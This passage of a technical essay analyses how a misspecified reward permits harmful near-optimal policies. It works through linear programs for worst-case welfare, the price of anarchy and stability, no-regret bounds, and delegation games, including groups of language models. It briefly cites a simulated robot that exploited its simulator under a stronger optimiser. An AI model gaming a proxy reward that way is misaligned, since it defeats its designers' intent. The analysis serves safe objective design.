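An example from Wu and colleagues shows how much the two versions can differ. An agent on a small grid can walk to a goal worth 3 or a goal worth 2. The designer can place up to 1 unit of reward on a square on the way to the goal worth 2, and gains 1 if the agent passes through that square. If the designer places the whole unit there, the two routes tie at 3. With any less, the agent goes to the goal worth 3. The strong value is therefore 1 and the weak value is 0.

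Ties do not always produce a gap. In a variant of this grid, Wu and colleagues removed an obstacle, which gave each route a twin that always earns the same reward. No placement can then make one route the agent's only best response. But if a route passes through the designer's square, its twin does too, so the designer does equally well with either. The number of tied policies is therefore a poor guide to the harm a tie can do.

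The weak version may have no solution. Suppose the designer can give the robot 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom without reducing the household's welfare, but each time the robot cleans the kitchen, the designer gives it k points, which reduces the household's welfare by k. For any small k above 0, the robot cleans all three rooms and the household's welfare is 3 − k. A smaller positive k is always better, since welfare is 2.9 when k = 0.1 and 2.99 when k = 0.01. But at k = 0, cleaning and skipping the kitchen earn equal reward, so in the weak version the robot skips it and welfare falls to 2. Welfare can get as close to 3 as the designer likes but never reach it, so no k is best. In the strong version, k = 0 is best and welfare is 3.

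Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which the leader chooses its first action with probability p. The follower's best response gives the leader 3 + p when p is below one half and 1 + p when p is above it. At one half the follower is indifferent, so the leader gets 3.5 if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour and 1.5 otherwise. A leader who expects the follower to break ties against it can get 3.49 with p = 0.49 and 3.499 with p = 0.499, but never 3.5. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) proves that an optimistic equilibrium always exists in the games it studies and gives another small game that has no pessimistic equilibrium.

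With slack, the same difficulty appears at the edge. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which the leader can get arbitrarily close to 1 by keeping a harmful response just outside the slack, but gets 0 if that response lies exactly on the edge and counts as acceptable. They therefore count only responses strictly inside the slack, and prove that every game then has a solution. Including the edge is better for judging a fixed reward when policies can act at random. Under [1, 1, 0.01] with a slack of 0.01, a strict inequality would let the robot clean the kitchen with any probability above 0 but not with probability 0, so the worst value would approach 2 without reaching it.

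According to *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025), most work on such two-level problems adopts the optimistic assumption. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) cites a theorem by von Stengel and Zamir as a strong justification for this. For most choices of payoffs, the leader's highest and lowest payoffs are equal, because the leader can get almost all of the optimistic value by adjusting its strategy slightly, however the follower breaks ties.

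The theorem is little help to someone judging an existing objective, because it assumes that the leader makes the adjustment, and the designer of [1, 1, 0] has not. It also covers most payoffs but not all, and an omission sets the reward for the kitchen to exactly 0. In the grid example, the designer has no budget left for an adjustment.

### Computing both ends with a linear program

Even a task with 20 states and four actions has about a trillion deterministic policies, too many to list. Linear programming can find the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum without listing them, provided the constraints are also written as weighted sums. It applies here because both returns are weighted sums of the occupancy measure's entries, F(s, a).

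The program needs to know which values of F(s, a) some policy can produce. Wu and colleagues give the conditions: no value is negative, and for every state s

Σₐ F(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) × F(s′, a′)

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The sum on the right runs over all states s′ and actions a′. These equations, called the flow constraints, set the discounted visits to s, on the left, equal to starts in s plus arrivals from the previous step, on the right.

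The calculation takes four steps:

1. Maximise Σ R_proxy(s, a) × F(s, a) under the flow constraints. The result is M.
2. Add the floor Σ R_proxy(s, a) × F(s, a) ≥ M − ε and minimise Σ R_true(s, a) × F(s, a). The result is W(ε).
3. Keep the floor and maximise the same sum. The result is B(ε).
4. Remove the floor and maximise it again. The result is V.

With 1,000 states and four actions, each program has 4,000 unknowns and at most 1,001 constraints, not counting the requirement that no unknown is negative. Standard software can easily solve a program of this size. The probability that the policy takes action a in state s is F(s, a) divided by the total of F over all actions in that state. In states that the policy never visits, it can be assigned any action.

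Suppose the cleaning robot goes through the attic, bedroom and kitchen in turn, without discounting, and either cleans or skips each one. The flow constraints then require one visit to each room. The only unknowns left are the probabilities a, b and k that it cleans the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. For the proxy [1, 1, 0.01] and a slack of 0.005, step 2 is:

minimise a + b + k, subject to a + b + 0.01k ≥ 2.005

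Each probability lies between 0 and 1. Lowering welfare by 1 uses up 0.01 of slack in the kitchen but a full 1 in either of the other rooms, so the worst policy cuts back only on the kitchen. It always cleans the other two rooms and cleans the kitchen half the time (a = b = 1, k = 0.5), which gives W = 2.5.

The worst policy usually has a simple form. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) notes that with one constraint, such as the proxy floor, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) generalises this to W constraints, where some optimal policy is a mixture of at most W + 1 deterministic policies, each differing from the next in one state. A designer can therefore read the worst policy and see where the harm comes from.

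The result holds only for the environment in the program. For example, the matching taxi networks that Gross and colleagues trained would add nothing to the gap on the five-job task, no matter how much they differed on longer tasks.

### How the slack changes the result

More slack admits more policies, so the worst value W(ε) can only fall and the best value B(ε) can only rise. W(ε) is also convex and B(ε) concave, because the agent can mix policies. Suppose it tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between the worst policy at slack 0 and the worst policy at slack 0.01. On average it falls at most 0.005 short of the best proxy return, and its true welfare is the average of the two policies' welfare. The worst value at slack 0.005 can therefore be no higher than that average. The same argument works for any two slacks and any odds, so between any two of its points W(ε) never rises above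 the straight line joining them. Mixing two best policies shows in the same way that B(ε) never falls below such a line.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) use this mixing argument in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* to prove concavity when an agent maximises one return while keeping others at or above set minimums. Nemesch, Ruzika and colleagues (2026) state in *Approximation Algorithms for Right-Hand-Side Parametric Linear Programming Problems* that the minimum of a linear program traces a continuous, convex curve made of straight pieces as a limit in the constraints varies. The convexity of the worst value also follows from this general fact.

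| Slack | Worst value, [1, 1, 0] | Worst value, [1, 1, 0.01] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.005 | 1.995 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.91 |

For [1, 1, 0.01], the worst value is 3 − 100ε up to a slack of 0.01, and beyond that it falls by one unit per unit of slack. At a slack of 0.1, the 0.01 reward for the kitchen makes almost no difference to the worst value. Because W(ε) is convex, it falls fastest at the smallest slacks, so a calculation that covers only exact ties can miss most of the loss.

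Convexity also saves computation, because the line through two computed points is an upper bound on the worst value between them and a lower bound beyond them. Nemesch and colleagues note that the number of straight pieces in the curve can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem, so computing a few points is often better than tracing the whole curve.

The designer can also bound the fall in advance using the margin m, the difference in proxy return between the optimal deterministic policies and the next best. Any policy has the same occupancy measure as some mixture of deterministic policies. If the policy's return is within ε of the best, non-optimal policies make up at most ε/m of the mixture. With m = 0.01 and a slack of ε = 0.001, their share is at most a tenth, so the worst value can fall by at most a tenth of the distance from W(0) to the lowest attainable welfare.

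These shapes depend on the agent being able to randomize and on the reward staying fixed as the slack changes. If the agent can't randomize, the worst value falls in steps. Under [1, 1, 0.01], it stays at 3 until the slack reaches 0.01, then at 2 until the slack reaches 1.01. Gan and colleagues show that if the leader chooses a new strategy for each level of slack, its guaranteed payoff can be neither convex nor concave.

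Even when the reward is chosen afresh, slack can cause a large loss. Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, study a principal who pays an agent according to results. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, a slack of δ lowers the principal's payoff by at most 2√δ − δ, and in some cases by nearly that much. For δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.19. The loss is the same in the kitchen example. With a slack of 0.01, a robot paid k for the kitchen can skip it with probability 0.01/k, so a higher payment makes the robot more reliable but leaves the household with less. The best compromise is k = 0.1, which guarantees the household 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.81 instead of 3.

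### Problems too large for a linear program

A language model has far too many states for a linear program, so finding the worst policy requires training instead. Researchers already use a suitable method to find varied solutions to a task. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) makes policies as different from one another as possible while requiring each to earn at least a fraction α of the best return. Under the same constraint, minimizing true welfare instead of maximizing variety gives a search for W(ε), and maximizing true welfare gives a search for B(ε).

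In practice, the agent trains on a combined reward. *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality* (2023) adds λ times the second objective to the task reward. Training raises the multiplier λ while the policy meets the floor and lowers it when the policy falls short. To find the worst policy, the agent trains on R_proxy − λR_true. *Trajectory First* (2025) uses the same kind of constraint and also adjusts the multiplier during training.

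Paternain and colleagues prove that this approach introduces no error in principle, provided that some policy does strictly better than the floor. Any slack ε > 0 ensures this, because the highest proxy return then exceeds the floor by ε. They also show that using a neural network adds little error. Suppose a network can match any policy's action probabilities in every state to within a total of 0.001. With γ = 0.99, the occupancies, which sum to 1 for each policy, then differ by at most 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1 in total.

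The combined reward also gives a guarantee. Let X be the highest return that any policy can earn under R_proxy − λR_true. Every policy that meets the floor then has true welfare of at least

(M − ε − X) / λ

For the proxy [1, 1, 0.01] with λ = 0.01, the combined rewards are 0.99, 0.99 and 0, so X = 1.98. With a slack of 0.005, the guarantee is (2.005 − 1.98)/0.01 = 2.5, which equals the worst value from the linear program. With λ = 0.02, the guarantee falls to 2.25, which is still true but weaker.

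In a large problem, we can rarely prove that training has found the highest return. If training underestimates X, the guarantee comes out too high. Any harmful policy the search finds within the slack shows that the worst value is at least that bad, but finding none may only mean that the search was weak.

### Choosing the slack, the scale and the people who count

The slack should cover at least the amount by which training usually falls short and the error in measuring returns. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) shows how large that error can be. Among medical-image classifiers built to be equally good, measured accuracy differed by up to 16 percent, and models that did well on the validation data often did worse on the test data, so picking the top scorer is close to picking at random.

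Similar scores also don't imply similar behaviour. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) points out that if a classifier is wrong on 10 percent of cases, another with almost the same accuracy could disagree with it on up to 20 percent, because they can err on different cases.

DOMiNO sets the slack as a fraction of the best return, which is convenient, but the size of the slack then depends on where the reward scale starts. Under [1, 1, 0], a floor at 90 percent of the best return is 1.8, so the slack is 0.2. If the designer adds 10 points for finishing the day, which every policy earns, the best return becomes 12 and the floor 10.8. The slack is now 1.2, so the robot can skip the bedroom as well as the kitchen.

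Ratios of true welfare have the same weakness. Under the attic-only proxy, the best value is 3 and the worst is 1, so the difference is 2 and the ratio is 3. If the household also gets 10 from having a house, the values become 13 and 11. The difference is still 2, but the ratio falls to about 1.18. A ratio is also meaningless when the worst value is 0 or negative. Nemesch and colleagues must assume positive values to give guarantees in multiples of the optimum, and the price of anarchy, a ratio used for several agents, has the same limitation.

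A difference depends on the units of welfare, so differences aren't comparable across tasks that measure welfare differently. Dividing the gap by the full range of attainable welfare avoids both problems. For the cleaning robot, the range is 3 − 0 = 3, so the normalized gap is 2/3 for the attic-only proxy, 1/3 for [1, 1, 0], and 1 for a constant reward.

The result also depends on whose welfare the designer counts. In the contracts that Bacchiocchi and colleagues study, the principal's utility is the value of the results minus the payment to the agent, while social welfare is that value minus the agent's costs. The payment lowers the principal's utility but cancels out in social welfare, so the agent's worst response for the principal may not be the worst for social welfare.

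Suppose the robot cleans the kitchen at night and the noise lowers the neighbours' welfare by 2. Under [1, 1, 0], the household gets 3 with a clean kitchen and 2 without. The totals for the household and neighbours together are 1 with a clean kitchen and 2 without, so the tied policy that is better for the household is worse for the two groups combined. The worst values for separate groups can't be added to find the worst total, because they may come from different policies. Here, the household's worst value is 2 and the neighbours' is −2, which add up to 0, but the lowest total under any tied policy is 1.

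### Worst case or likely case

Many people will object that W(ε) is too pessimistic. Training favours some policies over others, and it doesn't search for the most harmful one within the slack. On this view, a designer should average over the policies training is likely to produce.

Average welfare is easy to compute once the probabilities are given. If all four top-scoring sets of rooms under the attic-only proxy are equally likely, average welfare is 2, and the worst value is 1. Another option is to take a weighted average of the best and worst cases. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* describes weighting the optimistic case by a probability of cooperation θ and the pessimistic case by 1 − θ. For [1, 1, 0] with θ = 0.8, the weighted average is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8.

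Wu and colleagues use a quantal response model, in which the agent sometimes takes worse actions, but exponentially less often as their payoff falls. A constant τ sets how much it errs. Under [1, 1, 0.01] with τ = 0.01, the robot almost always cleans the attic and bedroom and cleans the kitchen about 73 percent of the time. Expected welfare is therefore about 2.73, compared with a worst value of 2 at a slack of 0.01.

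The objection is strongest for training methods that break ties in a known way. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, studies language models trained on a pass/fail score. Infinitely many policies earn the highest score, since any mixture of passing answers earns it. A common remedy subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the KL divergence between the trained and original models' output probabilities. As the penalty's weight shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the original model restricted to passing answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

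In Dymetman's small example, three answers pass, and the restricted model gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Suppose the first two answers are worth 1 each and the third is worth 0. The worst value among the passing answers is then 0, but the restricted model's expected welfare is 0.20 + 0.44 = 0.64.

But a real network may be unable to represent that policy exactly. Dymetman compares two imperfect candidates. The first stays close to the restricted model and passes 93 percent of the time. The second passes 98 percent of the time but gives the third answer 88 percent of the time. When the penalty is weak enough, the second scores better on the objective. With the same values as before, expected welfare is about 0.60 for the first and 0.10 for the second. The tie-breaking rule that justified the optimistic estimate thus leads to an outcome near the worst case.

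A model that stalls near a mediocre answer may also never recover. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves this for some starting points, even with the true reward and a model able to give the best answer almost every time.

The likely policies also change as training methods improve. Skalse and colleagues defend their cautious definitions by arguing that researchers poorly understand optimisation in deep reinforcement learning and that its results vary a lot. They cite Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel under a better optimiser and scored so far above earlier agents that it broke the simulator. An average based on the earlier agents would have given that behaviour almost no weight.

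Without reliable probabilities, it makes sense to use the worst case. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) does this for models that predict about equally well. A practitioner's choice among them depends on unknown preferences, so its measure takes the worst case over every possible distribution of choices. Gan and colleagues likewise note that worst-case analysis requires much less knowledge of the follower than a probabilistic model does.

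The objection is still right that W(ε) does not predict what training will produce. If the worst value is 2.9 out of 3, the designer can rely on the objective without knowing how training breaks ties. If the worst value is 1, training may still produce a policy worth 3, but the designer needs evidence about the training method or the trained system to know that it will.

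## Several agents: the best and worst equilibrium

With one agent, an objective permits every policy whose proxy return is within the slack of the highest achievable. With several agents, there may be no single highest return to compare with, because each agent's return depends on what the others do.

Suppose two firms' AI agents must exchange data, and each agent chooses a protocol, X or Y. Protocol X encrypts customers' data and Y does not. If the agents choose different protocols, no data gets through.

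| Choices | Reward to each agent | True welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Both X (XX) | 1 | 10 |
| Both Y (YY) | 1 | 4 |
| One X, one Y | 0 | 0 |

The first agent does best by matching the second agent's choice of X or Y, so telling it to maximise its reward does not determine which it will pick. A central planner that controlled both agents would face an ordinary tie between XX and YY. Garrido-Merchán warns against treating agents that learn separately as one planner. The planner's problem has the same highest return, but it does not show which of several optimal combinations each agent will aim for. If one agent plays its half of XX and the other plays its half of YY, both earn 0.

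### Three kinds of equilibrium

Game theorists therefore look for stable combinations of choices. *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009) describes a Nash equilibrium as a combination of choices, one for each agent, from which no agent has an incentive to switch alone. XX and YY both qualify, since an agent that switches alone gets 0 instead of 1. These are pure equilibria, in which each agent plays a fixed action.

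The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent picks X with probability one half. Either choice then earns 0.5 on average, so neither agent gains by changing. The agents reach XX and YY a quarter of the time each, so average welfare is 2.5 + 1 = 3.5.

Agents that share a signal can coordinate in ways that independent agents cannot. Suppose a public coin toss recommends X to both agents on heads and Y to both on tails. An agent that hears "X" knows that the other heard it too, so it gains nothing by choosing Y, and average welfare is 7. This is a correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over combinations of choices in which each agent learns only its own part of the combination drawn and no agent gains by departing from any recommendation it might receive. The lecture notes *Algorithmic Game Theory* (2020) explain why such a distribution need not be a mixed Nash equilibrium.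 In a mixed equilibrium the agents randomise independently, so if XX and YY can both occur, XY and YX can too.

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each agent must decide before hearing any recommendation whether to follow every recommendation or commit to one fixed action, and no agent can expect to gain by committing. *Algorithmic Game Theory* (2018), notes from an earlier run of the same course, shows that every pure Nash equilibrium is also a mixed one, every mixed one is correlated, and every correlated one is coarse correlated.

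The wider classes can include much worse outcomes. Suppose there is also a protocol Z that connects to nothing and gives any agent that uses it a reward of −0.1. An agent told to use Z would always do better with X, so Z never appears in a correlated equilibrium. But suppose the signal recommends XX with probability 1/12, YY with probability 1/12 and ZZ with probability 10/12. An agent that always follows it earns 2/12 − 0.1 × 10/12 = 1/12 on average. An agent that commits to X connects only when the other agent is told to use X, so it also earns 1/12, and the same goes for Y. No agent gains by committing to one protocol, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Its welfare is 14/12, or about 1.17, while the worst correlated equilibrium has a welfare of 3.5.

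A designer can find such worst cases with a linear program, as with a single agent. The unknowns are the probabilities of the combinations of actions, and the conditions for a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium are limits on weighted sums of those probabilities. The program grows quickly, though, since ten agents with four actions each have about a million combinations. Mixed Nash equilibria do not fit this form, because the agents choose independently and the probability of each combination is therefore a product of unknowns.

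### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

In 1999, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed the "coordination ratio", later called the price of anarchy, which compares the worst Nash equilibrium with the best possible outcome. They worked with costs, so they divided the highest equilibrium cost by the lowest possible cost. For welfare, the price of anarchy is the highest attainable welfare divided by welfare at the worst equilibrium. In both cases, a ratio of 1 means that the worst equilibrium is as good as the best possible outcome.

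In Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's model, agents send traffic over parallel links, and each agent's delay is the total traffic on its link. The goal for the system as a whole is to minimize the expected traffic on the busiest link. With two agents, two identical links and one unit of traffic each, the best arrangement puts one agent on each link, so each link carries 1 unit. If both agents pick a link at random, neither can lower its expected delay by changing strategy, but they choose the same link half the time and the busiest link carries 1.5 units on average. They prove that the price of anarchy on two identical links is exactly 3/2 for any number of agents. With more links, it grows slowly but without limit.

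Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, compare the optimum with the best equilibrium rather than the worst. They reason that in many networks, a protocol proposes a solution that each user can accept or abandon. The protocol's designer wants the best solution that no user would abandon, and the price of stability measures how much worse that solution is than the optimum.

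The price of anarchy and the price of stability can differ greatly. In one of their examples, k users choose between a link costing 1 and a link costing k, and the users of each link share its cost equally. If everyone uses the expensive link, each pays 1, and a user who moved alone to the cheap link would also pay 1. Nobody gains by moving, so this is an equilibrium and the price of anarchy is k. Everyone using the cheap link is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1.

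For the protocol game, the price of stability is 10/10 = 1. The price of anarchy is 10/4 = 2.5 over pure equilibria, or 10/3.5 (about 2.9) with the mixed one included. In the terms used for one agent, the unrecoverable loss is 0 and the best-worst gap over pure equilibria is 6. The difference between the two prices measures what the designer could recover by steering the agents to a better equilibrium without changing their rewards. The price of stability extends the optimistic assumption about ties to several agents, and the price of anarchy extends the pessimistic one.

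The original papers defined social cost in terms of the agents' own costs, so their prices of anarchy and stability measure the harm from selfishness. In the protocol game, these prices also reflect the harm from a misspecified reward. If only the agents' rewards mattered, XX and YY would each be worth 2, and the price of anarchy over pure equilibria would be 1.

Sometimes even the best equilibrium costs more than the optimum. In another example from Anshelevich and colleagues, each user has a private link and all of them can share a common one. Suppose three users have private links costing 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and the common link costs 1.01. Sharing it is cheapest overall, at about 0.337 each. But the third user leaves, because their private link costs only 0.333. The other two now owe 0.505 each, so the second leaves for 0.5, and then the first leaves too. The only equilibrium costs 1.83 in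 total, so the price of stability is about 1.8. Anshelevich and colleagues prove that when k users split costs equally, the price of stability never exceeds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. For ten users that bound is about 2.9, whereas the price of anarchy can be 10.

The proof also gives a way to reach a good equilibrium. For each link of cost c with x users, compute c × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/x), then sum over all links. When one user switches, this total changes by exactly the change in that user's own bill. So if users start from the cheapest solution and take turns switching to lower their own bills, the total keeps falling until nobody wants to move. The total is never below the true cost, and it starts at no more than 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times the lowest cost, which proves the bound. However, the sequence of moves can be exponentially long, and deciding whether an equilibrium exists below a given cost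 is NP-hard.

### Choosing an equilibrium or changing the reward

A designer who wants XX might give each agent a bonus b for choosing X, whatever the other agent does. Any positive bonus would break the tie for a planner controlling both agents, but with separate agents YY remains an equilibrium unless b exceeds 1, because an agent at YY earns 1 and would earn only b by switching alone. If the bonus is given only when both agents choose X, YY remains an equilibrium however large the bonus is, because an agent that switches alone doesn't receive it.

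A smaller bonus still lowers how confident an agent must be that the other will choose X before it chooses X itself. If the other agent chooses X with probability q, then X earns q + b and Y earns 1 − q, so X is better when q is above (1 − b)/2. This threshold is one half without a bonus and one quarter with b = 0.5, so an agent whose partner has used X a third of the time would now choose X too. But in the mixed equilibrium, which has the lowest welfare, each agent chooses X with exactly the threshold probability, so the bonus lowers welfare there from 3.5 to 10/16 + 4 × 9/16 = 2.875. A designer who looked only at the price of anarchy over all Nash equilibria would therefore reject the bonus, even though it makes the good equilibrium easier to reach.

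Which equilibrium the agents reach can depend on how they learn. According to Garrido-Merchán, noisy independent learning selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, which need not be the one that earns the most. In a game like this one, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better against a partner equally likely to choose either action. Any positive bonus makes X risk-dominant, so a small bonus may be enough for such learners. Noisy learning can also lead to the worse equilibrium. Suppose Y earns 0.7 whether or not the other agent uses it. Both agents would still earn more at XX, but against a partner equally likely to choose either action, Y earns 0.7 and X earns 0.5, so noisy learners tend towards YY.

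Selecting the best equilibrium does not reduce the welfare loss in Pigou's network, a standard example in which a large number of drivers travel between two towns. One road always takes an hour. The other takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower, so in equilibrium everyone takes it and the average time is 1 hour. If half the drivers took each road, the average would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 hours, the lowest possible. The prices of anarchy and stability are therefore both 1/0.75 = 4/3. Anshelevich and colleagues note that routing games in which each driver is a negligible part of the traffic have essentially one equilibrium, so the two prices are equal.

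A toll on the second road equivalent to half an hour recovers the whole loss, if the toll is counted as a transfer of money and not as lost welfare. Drivers are then indifferent when x + 0.5 = 1, so half of them use each road and the average time is 0.75 hours. A smaller toll, equivalent to 0.1 hours, still lowers the average to 0.91 hours, with nine tenths of the drivers staying on the second road.

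When the price of stability is near 1 and the price of anarchy is high, a public signal or a common starting point may be enough to lead the agents to a good equilibrium. When the price of stability is high, the designer has to change the rewards or the available actions. A designer who can't influence which equilibrium the agents reach, as with some contracts or a solver trained against an auditor, has to judge the rewards by the worst equilibrium.

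### A bound that holds for agents still learning

Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, objects that these bounds mean something only if the agents actually reach a Nash equilibrium. His remedy is a condition called smoothness. Let s and s* be any two combinations of choices, let Cᵢ(s) be agent i's cost under s, and let C(s) be the sum of all the agents' costs. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth, with λ above 0 and μ below 1, if

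Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ × C(s*) + μ × C(s)

On the left, each agent in turn switches to its part of s* while the others stay at s. The condition means that if s* is much cheaper than s, some agent could capture part of the saving by moving alone. The bound follows in three steps, with s as an equilibrium and s* as the cheapest outcome:

1. No agent gains by switching alone, so Cᵢ(s) ≤ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) for every agent. Adding these up gives C(s) ≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ).
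2. By smoothness, C(s) ≤ λ × C(s*) + μ × C(s).
3. Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 1 − μ gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*).

The price of anarchy is therefore at most λ/(1 − μ). For Pigou's network, take λ = 1 and μ = 1/4. If the second road carries traffic x under s and y under s*, the condition for that road is xy ≤ y² + x²/4. This always holds, because the right side minus the left is (y − x/2)². The one-hour road also meets the condition, since its travel time doesn't depend on traffic. The bound is 1/(3/4) = 4/3, which equals the price of anarchy found above. The same λ and μ work for any network where each road's travel time is a fixed amount plus a multiple of its traffic, so none of these networks has a price of anarchy above 4/3.

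Only the first step assumes an equilibrium, and it can use the weaker assumption that every agent learns without regret. An agent's regret is its average cost over many rounds minus the average cost of the best single action it could have played throughout. An agent learns without regret if this difference shrinks to zero or below. The first step then holds for average costs, with an error that disappears over time, and the other steps stay the same. The bound λ/(1 − μ) therefore applies to the average outcome even if play never converges. A small remaining regret loosens the bound only slightly. For example, if drivers in Pigou's network still have an average regret of 0.03 hours, their average time is at most (0.75 + 0.03)/0.75 = 1.04 hours.

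Barakat (2025), in *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, explains that if no agent has regret of this kind, the overall frequencies of play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. To approach correlated equilibria, agents must meet a stricter standard: none would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Garrido-Merchán notes that authors often claim convergence to correlated equilibria for learning that meets only the weaker standard. In the example with protocol Z, this mistake would put the guaranteed welfare at 3.5, when it is at most 1.17.

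The result also assumes that the game stays the same. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (Crippa, Gur and Light, 2025) simulates two sellers who can each charge a price of 1 or 2. Halfway through the season, customers become more sensitive to price, and each seller's best price drops from 2 to 1. Both sellers use a standard no-regret algorithm. Their prices converge to 2 in the first half but do not converge to 1 in the second. The algorithm's guarantee compares it with a single fixed price for the whole season, which is a poor standard once the market has changed. Crippa and colleagues prove that learners measured against a benchmark that can switch actions can follow a slowly changing game and have better welfare guarantees in it.

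Smoothness bounds the sum of the costs that the agents bear, so when the reward is misspecified, the bound carries over to true welfare only if the two stay in proportion. Suppose pollution makes the true cost of each traffic pattern between 0 and 20 percent higher than the drivers' total cost. The worst equilibrium can then cost up to 1.2 × 4/3 = 1.6 times the true optimum. In the protocol game, welfare per unit of total reward is 5 at XX and 2 at YY, so even if we considered only these two outcomes, a bound on lost reward would have to be multiplied by 2.5 to apply to welfare.

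### Misaligned agents and agents that fail to cooperate

A poor equilibrium can arise because the agents have the wrong objectives or because they work badly together. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates these two causes. In a delegation game, each human principal hands a decision to one machine agent, and the agents then play a game whose outcome affects all the principals. Control is the relation between an agent and its own principal, and cooperation is the relation among the agents.

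In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 and a beach road worth 2. If both choose the motorway, each loses 3 to congestion, and if both choose the beach road, each loses 2. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and earn 3 each. If they took different roads, they would earn 6 and 2, a total of 8 instead of 6, so the outcome is a failure of cooperation. There is a failure of control if a car takes the motorway when its passenger would rather see the beach.

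By this standard, agents that settle on YY in the protocol game are cooperating perfectly, since they earn the highest joint reward available. Their principals still get 4 instead of 10, and that loss is entirely a failure of control. In the mixed equilibrium, the agents also fail to cooperate, since they lose half their own reward. Training agents to coordinate better could fix the cooperation failure without fixing the control failure.

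Sourbut and colleagues divide each relation again, into alignment (how similar the preferences are) and capability (how well the agents pursue them). An agent's individual capability is 1 − ε, where ε is the share of its attainable range that it loses by not responding optimally. They measure collective capability, CC, from the worst equilibrium upwards. It is 0 if the agents do no better than that equilibrium and 1 if they get as close to the highest welfare as their individual capabilities allow. When each agent's reward is exactly its principal's utility, their main theorem reduces to

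loss ≤ (w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC) × (w* − w₀)

Here w* is the highest average welfare, w₀ is the average welfare at the worst exact equilibrium, and w_ε is the lowest average welfare when agents make errors of size ε. For error-free cars with aligned passengers, w* is 4 and w₀ is 3, so the loss is at most 1 − CC. For each principal and their agent, misalignment adds a term that grows with the distance between their preferences. Another term is added when the agents' rewards give the principals different relative weights than true welfare does.

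Sourbut and colleagues prove that almost all welfare can be lost despite perfect control in games with two agents, two actions and a single equilibrium. Suppose two agents earn 99 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 100 and the other earns 0. Each agent earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.

They also show that nearly identical preferences do not protect agents from a bad equilibrium. One example is the traveller's dilemma, a standard game in which two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, and if the numbers differ, the agent that named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Both agents want high numbers, but undercutting 100 with 99 earns 101, undercutting 99 with 98 earns 100, and so on down. The only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

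Small errors are more dangerous with several agents than with one, because a single agent's proxy return can fall by no more than the slack. Sourbut and colleagues prove that for any positive level of error, there is a game in which every exact equilibrium is ideal, but agents that each respond almost optimally can end up near the lowest possible welfare. Many games are much more robust. In their simulations of random games with about ten outcomes, alignment affected the principals' welfare more than capability did, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games.

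### Prices for groups of language models

*ALIGN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a delegation game to answer mathematics questions. Three language models each generate candidate answers and submit one, and a fourth model, the principal, ranks the submissions and picks the final answer. Each agent's reward combines its rank with how consistently it produces that answer itself. Over the rounds, the agents shift towards answers that earned higher rewards.

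They define each price in two ways. The multiplicative price is the value of the best available answer divided by the value the principal gets, and the additive price is the first value minus the second. For the protocol game's pure equilibria, the multiplicative price of anarchy is 2.5 and the additive one is 6.

Their main theorem compares several agents with one agent that generates the same total number of candidates. At equilibrium, the principal does at least as well with several agents if three assumptions hold:

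- No agent submits an answer when it has another that is at least as good for both itself and the principal, and better for one of them.
- The agents are alike in how many candidates they generate and how good those tend to be.
- The agents' preferences do not run against the principal's.

Two lemmas that Zhu and colleagues take from earlier work by Shin and co-authors show what can happen otherwise. In the first, one agent is misaligned and much stronger than the rest, and the additive price of stability can be almost L on a scale from 0 to L. Even the best equilibrium is then nearly worthless to the principal, so selecting among equilibria cannot help. In the second, the agents are similar and their interests oppose the principal's. No selection rule chosen without knowing how good the answers are can then guarantee more than the best of the agents' worst answers. If three agents each hold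 two answers, worth 0.2 and 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.1 and 0.8, the best answer is worth 0.9 but the guarantee is at most 0.3.

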